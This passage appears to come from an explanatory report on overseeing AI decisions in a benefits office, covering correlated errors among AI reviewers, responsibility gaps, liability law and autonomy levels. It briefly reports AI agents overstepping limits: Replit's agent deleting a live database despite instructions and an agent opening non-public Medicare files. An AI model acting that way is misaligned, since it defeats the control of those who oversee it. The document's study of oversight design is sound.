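Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after they allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge marks a wrong answer right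 if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer wrong if it would have missed the question itself.

Agreement between the office's two AI systems is therefore only modest evidence that a decision is correct. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. If a benefit began last month and both systems refuse every claim for it, a person should review those refusals first.

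### When one AI model reviews another's work

Reviewing a model's work for faults could be easier than deciding again from scratch. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested such reviews on 30 pieces of work by one of Anthropic's Claude models: ten computer programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One review by the same model, in a fresh session, found 56 errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by the original model.

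The difference may come from GPT-5.4 being better at the job, so this is weaker evidence for using a different reviewer than it appears. On the 29 pieces where Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 errors and GPT-5.4 found 76, a gap that chance could explain. The two reviewers also weren't independent. Both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected for independent reviewers with the same success rates.

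The study is a single-author preprint, and its headline figures come from the best pair of reviews for each method. In other runs, mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and pairs of reviews by the original model found as few as 30.0%. A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Song reports these problems and excludes one set of reviews whose origin was doubtful. The result is worth following up, but an office shouldn't choose its software based on it.

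Reviewers from other developers raised 1,995 false alarms, and Song attributes 187 of them to gaps in what the reviewing model had learned. In most of these 187, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature of the original model did not exist. An office could have the same problem if it bought a checker trained before parliament created a new benefit.

Mistakes like these do more damage when the reviewer can change the work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each program and submitted a final version, but could not run any code.

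| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

The last two columns correspond to c and f. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones (c) and broke 12% of the right ones (f). Because so few of Claude's programs were wrong, the review broke far more programs than it fixed.

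Codex corrected 21 of its 33 wrong programs when it reviewed its own work, so many of its errors must have been slips that a second attempt avoids rather than persistent blind spots. Claude's review of its own work produced no net improvement. The most successful review was Claude's of Codex's programs, but it left only 89.7% of them correct, slightly below the 91.4% Claude achieved alone, and cost about twice as much per problem.

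Xiang told the technology site LeadDev, in *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), that people should always want a more capable model to review the work. The table supports him, although 116 problems are few, and Suzhen Zhong, a researcher LeadDev also interviewed, warned that it is hard to reproduce the conditions of real projects in benchmarks. An office that already uses the most capable system, or a company building the most capable model in the world, can't follow this advice because it has no better model to review the work.

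The office could instead add several reviewers and follow the majority, but that can also backfire. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges helps only if it raises the approval rate for right answers by a larger factor than the approval rate for wrong ones. Suppose one judge approves 90% of the office's 9,500 right decisions and 30% of its 500 wrong ones. Then 150 of the 8,700 approved decisions are wrong, or 1.7%. If a panel approves 95% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones, 200 of 9,225 are wrong, or 2.2%. Iyengar found that adding AI judges made results worse in this way on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions, so the office would have to test its own panel.

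Some errors may escape a whole panel because none of the models has learned the relevant rule. In one of Zietsman's small experiments, four AI reviewers from three model families each read five faulty programs five times. One program swapped the fuel reserves that international rules set for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. The other three never did, and all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule. Including a different model helped with this fault, but none of the 20 reviews noticed that another program broke a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes. Tests written in advance caught every fault, although Zietsman concedes that they had an unfair advantage, because whoever wrote them knew where the faults were.

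### When comparing records fails

Comparing data avoids some of these difficulties because a payroll report shares no training data with an AI model. This method depends on the records having independent errors and on a correct rule for comparing them.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The Airbus A330 had three probes, so its computers could compare them. The computers discard a reading that strays too far from the others, and if the remaining two then disagree, they discard those too. This works well when one probe breaks, but all three were the same model and flew through the same ice, and their readings became unreliable at almost the same time. The autopilot disconnected, and French investigators found that the crew, now flying by hand, raised the nose until the wings stalled and didn't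 recover. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The comparison detected that something was wrong, which is better than continuing with a false speed, but it couldn't supply the true speed because no reading could be trusted. If two probes had frozen at the same false reading, the computers would have discarded the third probe's correct reading without warning. The accident doesn't support relying on human checks either, because the pilots had other instruments and still lost control. Three sensors that fail for the same reason are little better than one. The same would be true of the office's three income figures if one company's payroll software had supplied them all.

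Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty comparison. The tax office had each person's yearly income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. When the yearly total didn't seem to match what a person had reported, the software divided that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate a debt as if she had failed to declare that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Her tax record and her reports are both correct, and anyone with her payslips could see that they are consistent. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. By then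 the scheme had issued debts to hundreds of thousands of people.

The failures in Air France 447 and Robodebt need different remedies. When sensors or records can fail together, an organisation needs a source that fails for a different reason. For example, pilots with unreliable airspeed readings can set a known nose angle and engine thrust, neither of which depends on the probes. When a rule is wrong, more sources help only if somebody uses them to test the rule. A second system using Robodebt's averaging rule would have confirmed every debt.

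### Checks that restore independence

If a checker misses the same share of errors on hard claims as on easy ones, t is constant and the covariance in the formula is zero. Such a checker can be useful without being very accurate. If it misses 30% of errors, 150 of the decider's 500 errors get through. The second AI system, which is right 95% of the time but tends to fail on the same claims as the decider, lets through 169.

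Comparison with a separate record can work almost like this. If the decider misreads blurred payslips, any other system would also find them hard to read, but the blur doesn't affect the employer's electronic report. The comparison helps much less when a claim is hard because the law is complicated. The office therefore needs to find out why the hardest tenth of its claims are hard before it chooses a check.

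Deterministic tests and rules catch the errors they cover no matter how hard the case is for an AI model, even if three language models would approve the decision. According to Ghanem, the weakness of these checks is limited coverage rather than a lack of independence.

A test written in advance could have exposed the fault in Robodebt. It would check that the software finds no debt for someone who earned all her income before her claim began and reported it correctly. Robodebt's averaging rule fails this test. But somebody who knows the law has to think of the case. Ghanem points out that if a language model writes both the software and its tests, the tests inherit the model's assumptions.

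Ghanem's example of a proof concerns seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers proved to match its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work properly. A proof also doesn't correct a wrong specification. Engineers could have validly proved that Robodebt's software divided by 26 correctly, even though that was the wrong calculation to specify.

Suppose 100 of the 169 shared errors in the benefits office are misread incomes, and the employers' reports expose 90 of them, leaving 79 errors. Many of these will concern letters about illness, or whether two people count as a couple, where no record or rule settles the answer. For these claims the office can try a model from another developer, but it should measure how often that model misses the deciding model's errors, and repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its software.

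It can measure a caseworker in the same way. People who learned from the same manual also make similar mistakes, as the 27 students showed. Ghanem replies that a person and an AI model learn in different ways, so their errors probably overlap less than those of two models. His evidence is mostly that images altered to deceive classifiers barely fool people, so his point is plausible but unproven for benefit claims.

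If he is right, a less accurate reviewer can be the better check. Suppose a caseworker decides claims without seeing the decider's answers, and gets 8% of all claims wrong but only 30% of those the decider gets wrong. She would miss 150 of the decider's 500 errors, fewer than the checker that is right 95% of the time would miss. But she would also get 650 claims wrong that the decider got right, so the office couldn't just replace the decider's answers with hers.

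## Who answers for an error

None of the checks described so far stops every wrong decision. The caseworker who decides claims without seeing the system's answers lets 150 of its errors through, and the second AI system lets 169 through. Each error affects a claimant or public funds, and somebody may ask the office to answer for it.

### Explaining, taking the blame and paying

Accountability for a decision can mean having to explain it, deserving blame for it, or having to pay for the harm it caused. A statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, lists these three separately (quoted in Verdicchio and Perin, 2022, *When Doctors and AI Interact*). They often fall to different people. An insurer pays for a burnt house although it did nothing wrong. A driver who jumps a red light and hits nobody deserves blame but owes no compensation. A retired official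 may be able to explain a rule that she didn't write.

The European Group on Ethics holds that people can't shift any responsibility for an error onto a machine. Verdicchio and Perin's reason is that an AI system has no awareness of a decision as its own. They also discuss the opposite view, that a robot could be as blameworthy as a person if nothing outside it forced its actions. The dispute matters little to a claimant, because software has no money to pay her. Corrêa and colleagues add that the law makes people liable partly to deter them from doing the same thing again, and that so far only humans can be deterred.

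### One refused claim

Suppose a claimant earns €1,400 a month and the income limit is €2,000. The system misreads her blurred payslip as €2,400 and refuses a benefit worth €450 a month. She appeals, and after four months somebody compares the payslip with the employer's report and finds the mistake. By then the office owes her €1,800, and her landlord has charged her €60 for paying the rent late.

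The misreading is the same whether a caseworker or a second system checks the decision. The supplier can show which figure the system read, but probably can't explain why it mistook a 1 for a 2. Nobody did anything wrong that day, but the director knew the system would get about one claim in twenty wrong, so she can be asked why she accepted that rate and what she arranged for the people the errors would hurt.

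The two designs differ in who checks the refusal. If a caseworker had ten minutes with the payslip before confirming it, she can explain what she saw, and it is fair to blame her if she didn't look. If she had to get through 60 files an hour, she probably won't remember the claim, and the person who set the target deserves more of the blame. If a second AI system did the checking, it read the same blurred image and got the same figure, and there is no caseworker to ask about it. The director has to explain why she bought a second system to read the same payslip when she could have compared it with the employer's report.

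The letter then goes out, giving income above the limit as the reason. This reason is clear but false, so a claimant who knows what she earns can contest it, whether a person or an AI system checked the file.

The office pays the €1,800 under both designs, because she was legally entitled to it all along and doesn't have to prove fault. The €60 is harder to recover, since in many countries she would have to show that the office had acted wrongfully. The office may try to recover some of its costs from the supplier under their contract. The caseworker would hardly ever pay anything herself. Human oversight therefore changes who can explain the error and who gets the blame, but has little effect on who pays.

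### The responsibility gap

If nobody told a machine to do what it did, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

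Machines that learn in use don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's operator didn't tell the lifts to do this. The manufacturer supplied a sound method of learning but couldn't predict what the lifts would learn in that building. Some machines improve by trial and error, so their designers have to permit mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that its traditional ideas can't close.

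Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and calls having a person verify every output and take responsibility for it a trivial solution that can't work. If an expert were available to do that for every such system, nobody would need the system. The benefits office is in a similar position, because the ten caseworkers who could review every file properly could have come close to deciding the claims themselves.

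The argument is strongest for machines that keep changing while in use. But the office's supplier can train and test its system and then stop changing it, so that the director knows roughly how many errors to expect, though not on which claims. Matthias doesn't think this is enough, because knowing the error rate doesn't rule out a particular error, but that seems too strict. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't predict the result, but others may still hold him responsible for using a coin. A director who lets a system decide 10,000 claims, knowing that about 500 will be wrong, makes the same kind of choice.

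The remaining gap consists of errors that nobody could reasonably have expected. These are more likely with an AI agent than with a system that only grants or refuses claims. If an agent emails a claimant's landlord to ask about her income, and it had never written to landlords in tests, it may be unfair to blame anyone much. But she can still get compensation. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

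### Meaningful human control

Weapons that choose their own targets raise the same problem with higher stakes, and campaigners against them began to demand "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it by adapting a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and arrived at two conditions that a system must meet.

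Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend, and it must be able to respond correctly if those facts were different. They describe a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it relied on the snow in most of the wolf pictures and would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A benefits system that refused claims from one district because the old files contain many refusals from there could likewise be right most of the time and still fail this condition.

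The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

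Neither condition requires a person to take part in each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that being in the loop isn't enough for control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They also hold that a person can have control without being close to the outcome in time or place. The benefits office's director could therefore have meaningful control without reading each file, provided she understands the system.

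She may not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everybody means well, but nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, which leaves a gap in responsibility. In the office, the supplier's engineers may know that the system often misreads blurred payslips, while the director, who signs the annual report, does not. The remedy is fairly easy. The supplier gives the director its test results, someone trains her to interpret them, and the ministry tells her in writing that she answers for the decisions.

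This is a good reply to Matthias where testing can show what a system does, as it can for a system that grants and refuses claims. It is less convincing for an agent whose possible actions nobody can list, because it is unclear what the director would have to know to understand such an agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough, and want to limit how armies use them. They don't claim that every system can be brought under control.

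Control also doesn't guarantee good decisions. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame. A director who knowingly set the system to refuse honest claimants would be in the same position. The two conditions don't settle whose reasons the system should track, either. The finance ministry may care most about wrong payments, and the claimants about wrong refusals.

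### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person risks naming the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation.

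Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After a fault in the cooling system, the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

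Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The President's commission of inquiry wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", though it also found that the plant's problems were systemic. Elish points out that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that night, and that designers had created the control room where the operators misread the situation.

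Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she argues that news coverage and official statements concentrated on them and passed over people who had more control. She chose two famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. But the crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description well. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

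The same could happen to the caseworker who confirmed the €2,400. One way to judge whether she deserves the blame is to plant similar errors in her colleagues' files and give them the usual time. If they miss 60% of the errors, she did what most of them would have done, and the fault lies mainly in how the office organised the job. If they miss 5%, it is much fairer to hold her responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that operators have a duty to check, before they start, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot may be able to refuse a badly equipped aircraft, but a caseworker who refuses her only job because the software is opaque takes a much bigger risk, so relying on that duty alone would be unfair.

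If machines do the checking, there is no caseworker to blame for errors they had little control over. The blame might then reach the director, who had more control. It might also fall on the claimant for sending a blurred payslip, or on the computer, in which case nobody would answer for the error.

### Whether an organisation can answer without a reviewer

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot for an error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the trip, which Air Canada didn't allow. According to Business Law Today, the airline refused the refund but later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline pointed out that the chatbot had also given him a link to the right page.

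Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In its 2024 ruling, the tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

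According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The airline was negligent because it failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt didn't have to identify an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer.

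The ruling is good evidence that an organisation can be held liable for what its software does without human review, but it carries little legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. The ruling also depended on negligence. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error had been rare, the tribunal might have found that the airline had taken reasonable care, and Moffatt could have lost.

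Paying compensation is the easiest part of answering for an error. Blame is more awkward, particularly for a public office, because a fine would come out of taxpayers' money and the claimant is probably a taxpayer. The threat of consequences won't change anything unless someone inside the organisation has to face them. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware proposes that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Another executive, Daria Hvizdalova, wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. Both work for companies that sell automation, but their advice would protect the caseworker by making the director the system's named owner, and it fits what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require.

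Of the ways to answer for an error, explanation is the hardest to provide without people who work closely with the files. In October 2026 OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary hearing over an agent that had opened non-public files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Members of parliament can question a company in public and criticise its answers, but they can't award damages, so anyone who had lost money would have to seek compensation elsewhere. A hearing can obtain an account of events, but that account is only as good as what the company's staff can reconstruct. Establishing what happened can take years. The Australian government agreed to refund the unlawful Robodebt debts in 2020, but it took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish what officials had known about them.

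The same applies to a single claim. The director can explain why she bought the system and what error rate she accepted, but she can't explain one refusal among 3,000 unless somebody opens the file. Someone who reads it on appeal can explain the refusal to the claimant as well as the original reviewer could, and often better, with far less work than reviewing every refusal in advance. The need for someone to answer for errors is therefore a good argument for having a director with real authority and staff who can reopen cases, but a weak one for having a caseworker approve all 10,000 decisions in advance.

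### What liability law adds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for people injured by defective products to get compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

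Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to go on learning after the sale. One of Matthias's examples is a robotic pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. The manufacturer might have to pay for the child's injuries even though no programmer had taught the robot to gallop. It can still defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

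Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to an injured person by pointing to someone else's mistake, such as a human reviewer's failure to catch an error. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the doctor fails to notice, the patient can still claim in full from the software's maker, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

None of this helps the claimant get her €60, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. She could use it only if the refusal had made her ill, and then she would have to show that the software was defective and had caused the illness.

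The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped her more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The claimant is left with national law on the liability of public bodies, which varies by country. Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't directly regulate liability, but expect the duties it gives suppliers and users to influence who has to answer for harm. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The duty to explain again falls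 on the office and not on an individual reviewer.

### Logs and signatures

Whoever has to explain the refusal will depend on the office's records. If two systems checked each other, the log can include the image of the payslip, both readings of €2,400, the version of each program and the time. An appeals officer can then see at once that both systems made the same mistake. She can also find people who never appealed by searching the log for other refusals in which the payslip figure was more than €500 above the employer's report, which she couldn't do with signatures alone.

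The log may still contain no reason. If the system follows explicit rules, she can read the rule it applied. If it is a neural network, as Matthias points out, people can only infer what it has learned by testing how it behaves. This hardly matters for a misread payslip, because the wrong figure explains the refusal. It matters a great deal if the system decided that two flatmates were a couple and the log contains only "couple: 0.83". The office can rerun the claim with details changed, such as separate bank accounts, and see whether the answer changes. This gives a useful clue about what influenced the system, but it doesn't tell the claimant why the office thought she had a partner.

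A caseworker can write down the reasons for her decision, and the claimant can dispute them one by one. A signature without reasons only identifies a person, who may never have opened the file. If the caseworker gives her reasons months later, she may sincerely offer ones that she worked out from the file afterwards and didn't have when she decided.

Hvizdalova told ITPro that if people approve 99% of an AI system's proposals, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. But a perfect reviewer of a very accurate system would approve nearly everything too. A better record would contain something only a person who had looked at the file could supply. If the caseworker had to type in the monthly income from the payslip before seeing the system's figure, she would enter €1,400, and the mistake would be discovered before the letter went out.

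## Designs that divide the work between people and machines

A caseworker can copy one income figure from a payslip in seconds, but if she checks everything in all 10,000 files, the office will again need ten caseworkers. A fourth view is therefore that machines should handle data checks and routine decisions, with a few tasks reserved for people. Ghanem has worked out a detailed version for software security, and most of it also applies to a benefits office.

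Ghanem reserves three functions for people. They decide what the system should do, because every automatic check compares a decision with a specification that somebody else wrote. A named person or organisation answers for the results, because current law doesn't let anyone pass that duty to software. People also keep the power to halt the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted an AI model may have compromised every check that runs on it, but an outside halt still works. None of this requires a person to approve individual decisions. Ghanem adds that his argument depends on present law and technology, either of which could change.

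### Five levels and three roles

Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are ultimately about whether a person should approve each action or set limits in advance. These arrangements are Levels 2 and 3 on his five-level scale of autonomy, which starts at 0.

| Level | What happens | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the machine | The caseworker looks up a tax record and decides the claim |
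| L1, advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | The system suggests that two flatmates are a couple |
| L2, approved | The machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves | The system sends a refusal after the caseworker agrees |
| L3, bounded | The machine acts within limits that people set, and people can veto its actions and audit a sample | The system sends reminders, at most two per claim |
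| L4, full | The machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | The system sorts incoming post |

L2 puts a human in the loop. The person must form a judgement before she sees the machine's recommendation, and she needs evidence and enough time. Ghanem says that someone without these "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". L3 puts a human on the loop, and Ghanem calls the limits at this level an action envelope.

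He also divides the human overseer into three roles. The operator approves or performs single actions, as the caseworker does. The supervisor, perhaps a team leader, sets the envelopes, watches the system run and audits samples. The accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 and L4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results at every level. In the benefits office this is the director, who owns the office manual and can correct its treatment of scholarships, but only parliament can change the statute behind it.

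### Requesting a document and stopping a payment

Five criteria determine the highest level an action may reach. Consequence is the harm a wrong action would do. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Time-criticality is the time available relative to the time a competent person needs to review the action. Verifiability is whether a check exists that doesn't share the system's errors. Adversarial exposure is whether someone hostile can influence what the system reads, or whether the action alters the system itself.

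| Criterion | Requesting a missing document | Stopping a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low: an unnecessary letter | High: the claimant may miss her rent |
| Reversibility | Partial: the office can withdraw the request but not the letter | Low: the office can pay later but can't undo an eviction |
| Time-criticality | Low: the office has days | Usually low: the next payment run is days away |
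| Verifiability | High: a rule can tell whether the file contains a payslip | Depends on the reason for stopping |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | Higher: a forged letter could trigger it |

An action may reach L4 if its consequence and exposure are low, an independent check exists, and the machine can undo it quickly. The document request meets all of these conditions except the last, and Ghanem allows L3 when just one is missing. The system can therefore send requests by itself while the team leader reads a sample. But if the office automatically refuses anyone who doesn't reply within 14 days, the request is the first step of a refusal, and a caseworker should approve the refusal before it takes effect.

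Stopping a payment because of a higher income belongs at L2, since the caseworker can check the employer's report and then approve or reject the stop. Stopping it because two flatmates seem to be a couple belongs at L1, where she makes the decision herself, since there is no independent way to check.

Some stops are urgent. If someone changes a claimant's bank details an hour before the payment run, it could be fraud, and nobody has time to investigate. The system may then hold the payment at L3, provided that the hold expires automatically after a day or so.

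The rule has a loophole because it allows L3 whenever time is short and the action is either reversible or verifiable. Read literally, it would let the system permanently stop a payment minutes before the payment run, as long as some record supported the decision. An office could even cause the time shortage by scheduling its checks late. Elsewhere, Ghanem writes that an action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and the office should follow this stricter wording.

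He gives reversibility the most weight of the five criteria, and an accident in 2025 supports that choice. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its instructions prohibited changes. The data was recovered from a stored copy. Replit then separated test data from live data and made it easier to restore earlier versions.

### Sending only the disagreements to a person

Deciding the claims is the largest routine task. The office could have two AI systems decide all 10,000 and send a caseworker only those on which they disagree. How well this works depends on how correlated the systems' errors are. In the earlier example, they were correlated because the same tenth of claims was hard for both.

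| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the caseworker reads | 950 | 662 |
| Her time at ten minutes each | 158 hours | 110 hours |
| Wrong decisions on which the systems agree | 25 | 169 |
| Errors left if she settles 80% of her claims correctly | 215 | 301 |

Even when the systems' errors are correlated, the office cuts its errors from 500 to 301 using about two-thirds of one caseworker's month. If a third AI system of the same kind settled the disagreements instead, 369 errors would remain. The caseworker does better than the third system if she settles more than about 70% of the disagreements correctly.

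Research on text classifiers supports using disagreement to find errors. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), one model read the full narrative of each incident report and another read a synopsis. Ranking the disagreements first for review found more of the synopsis model's errors than a rival ranking did, whether a person could review 1% of the reports or 30%. But the models agreed on 88.7% of the reports and were wrong on 6.9% of those. A person reading only the disagreements would therefore miss errors in about 6% of all reports.

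The queue can shrink because the systems have become more accurate or because their errors have become more alike, and a director can't tell which from its length alone. Suppose it falls to 300 claims after a software update. That could mean each system still makes 500 errors and they share 350 of them, or that each now makes 200 errors and they share 50. In the extreme case, the two suppliers have switched to the same underlying model, the queue is empty, and all 500 errors go through.

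*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), which tested a similar queue, therefore concludes that agreement "cannot close a case".

### Reading a sample of the agreed claims

The remedy is for a person to read a random sample of the claims on which the systems agree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for medical systems and adds that the auditors shouldn't see the machine's verdict.

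If their errors are correlated, the two systems agree on 9,338 claims and are wrong on 169 of those. A sample of 500 of the agreed claims should contain about nine errors, compared with one or two if the errors were independent. A caseworker needs half a month to read the sample, so the office needs about 1.2 caseworkers to handle both the sample and the queue.

A much smaller sample would reveal little. According to *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), if a check of 40 items finds no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. In the benefits office, 7% of the agreed claims is more than 650 errors. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 files without an error.

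Checking the sample corrects only the nine errors found in it, but those errors can also show where the others are. Suppose nearly all nine concern people with several jobs or a foreign pension, the circumstances that make the hardest tenth of claims hard. The systems agree on 516 claims in that tenth, and 168 of those decisions are wrong. If the caseworker reads all 516 as well as the queue, she sees every shared error except one. At the same 80% accuracy, about 237 errors remain instead of 301, and she needs another 86 hours.

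The auditor also needs the statute beside her, since the office manual leaves out the scholarship exemption.

### Information the record doesn't contain

As Li and colleagues argue, some errors can be found only by comparing the system's own record with outside information. The scholarship is one example, and a change of bank details can be another.

Suppose the office receives a message from a claimant's online account, asking it to pay her benefit into a new bank account. The message looks the same whether she wrote it or a thief with her password did. Two AI systems that read it may agree and both be wrong, and a caseworker reading the same message does no better. The office could settle the question by calling the number she gave when she first applied, or by asking the bank who owns the new account, which a program can do.

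Li and colleagues want designers to ask what outside information a judgement needs before choosing who checks it and how often. Their example is a Deloitte report for the Australian government that included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. As with the invented references in biomedical papers, rereading the report wouldn't have exposed it.

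They also calculate how far apart the checks may be when an AI agent works through many steps. Suppose each step is right with a probability of at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were. The chance that L steps in a row are right is then at least p to the power L. If the office wants that chance to be at least τ, the longest stretch it should allow between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down to a whole number.

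If each step is right 99% of the time and the target is 90%, L*, the most steps an agent can take between checks, is 10, so an agent that takes 20 steps per claim needs a check halfway and another at the end. If each step is right only 95% of the time, L* falls to 2. At 10,000 claims a month, two checks per claim make 20,000 checks, so software has to do most of them. Li and colleagues accept checks by software once people have validated it, but they want a check before any irreversible action, however recent the last one was.

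The formula sets the spacing between checks but doesn't guarantee that they work. A check that never corrects anything adds nothing, and the office has to measure p on its own claims.

### Checkpoints, batches and AI assistants

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report on AI agents, in which Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. They recommend that organisations define points where a human decides, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also list four modes of oversight that organisations can combine.

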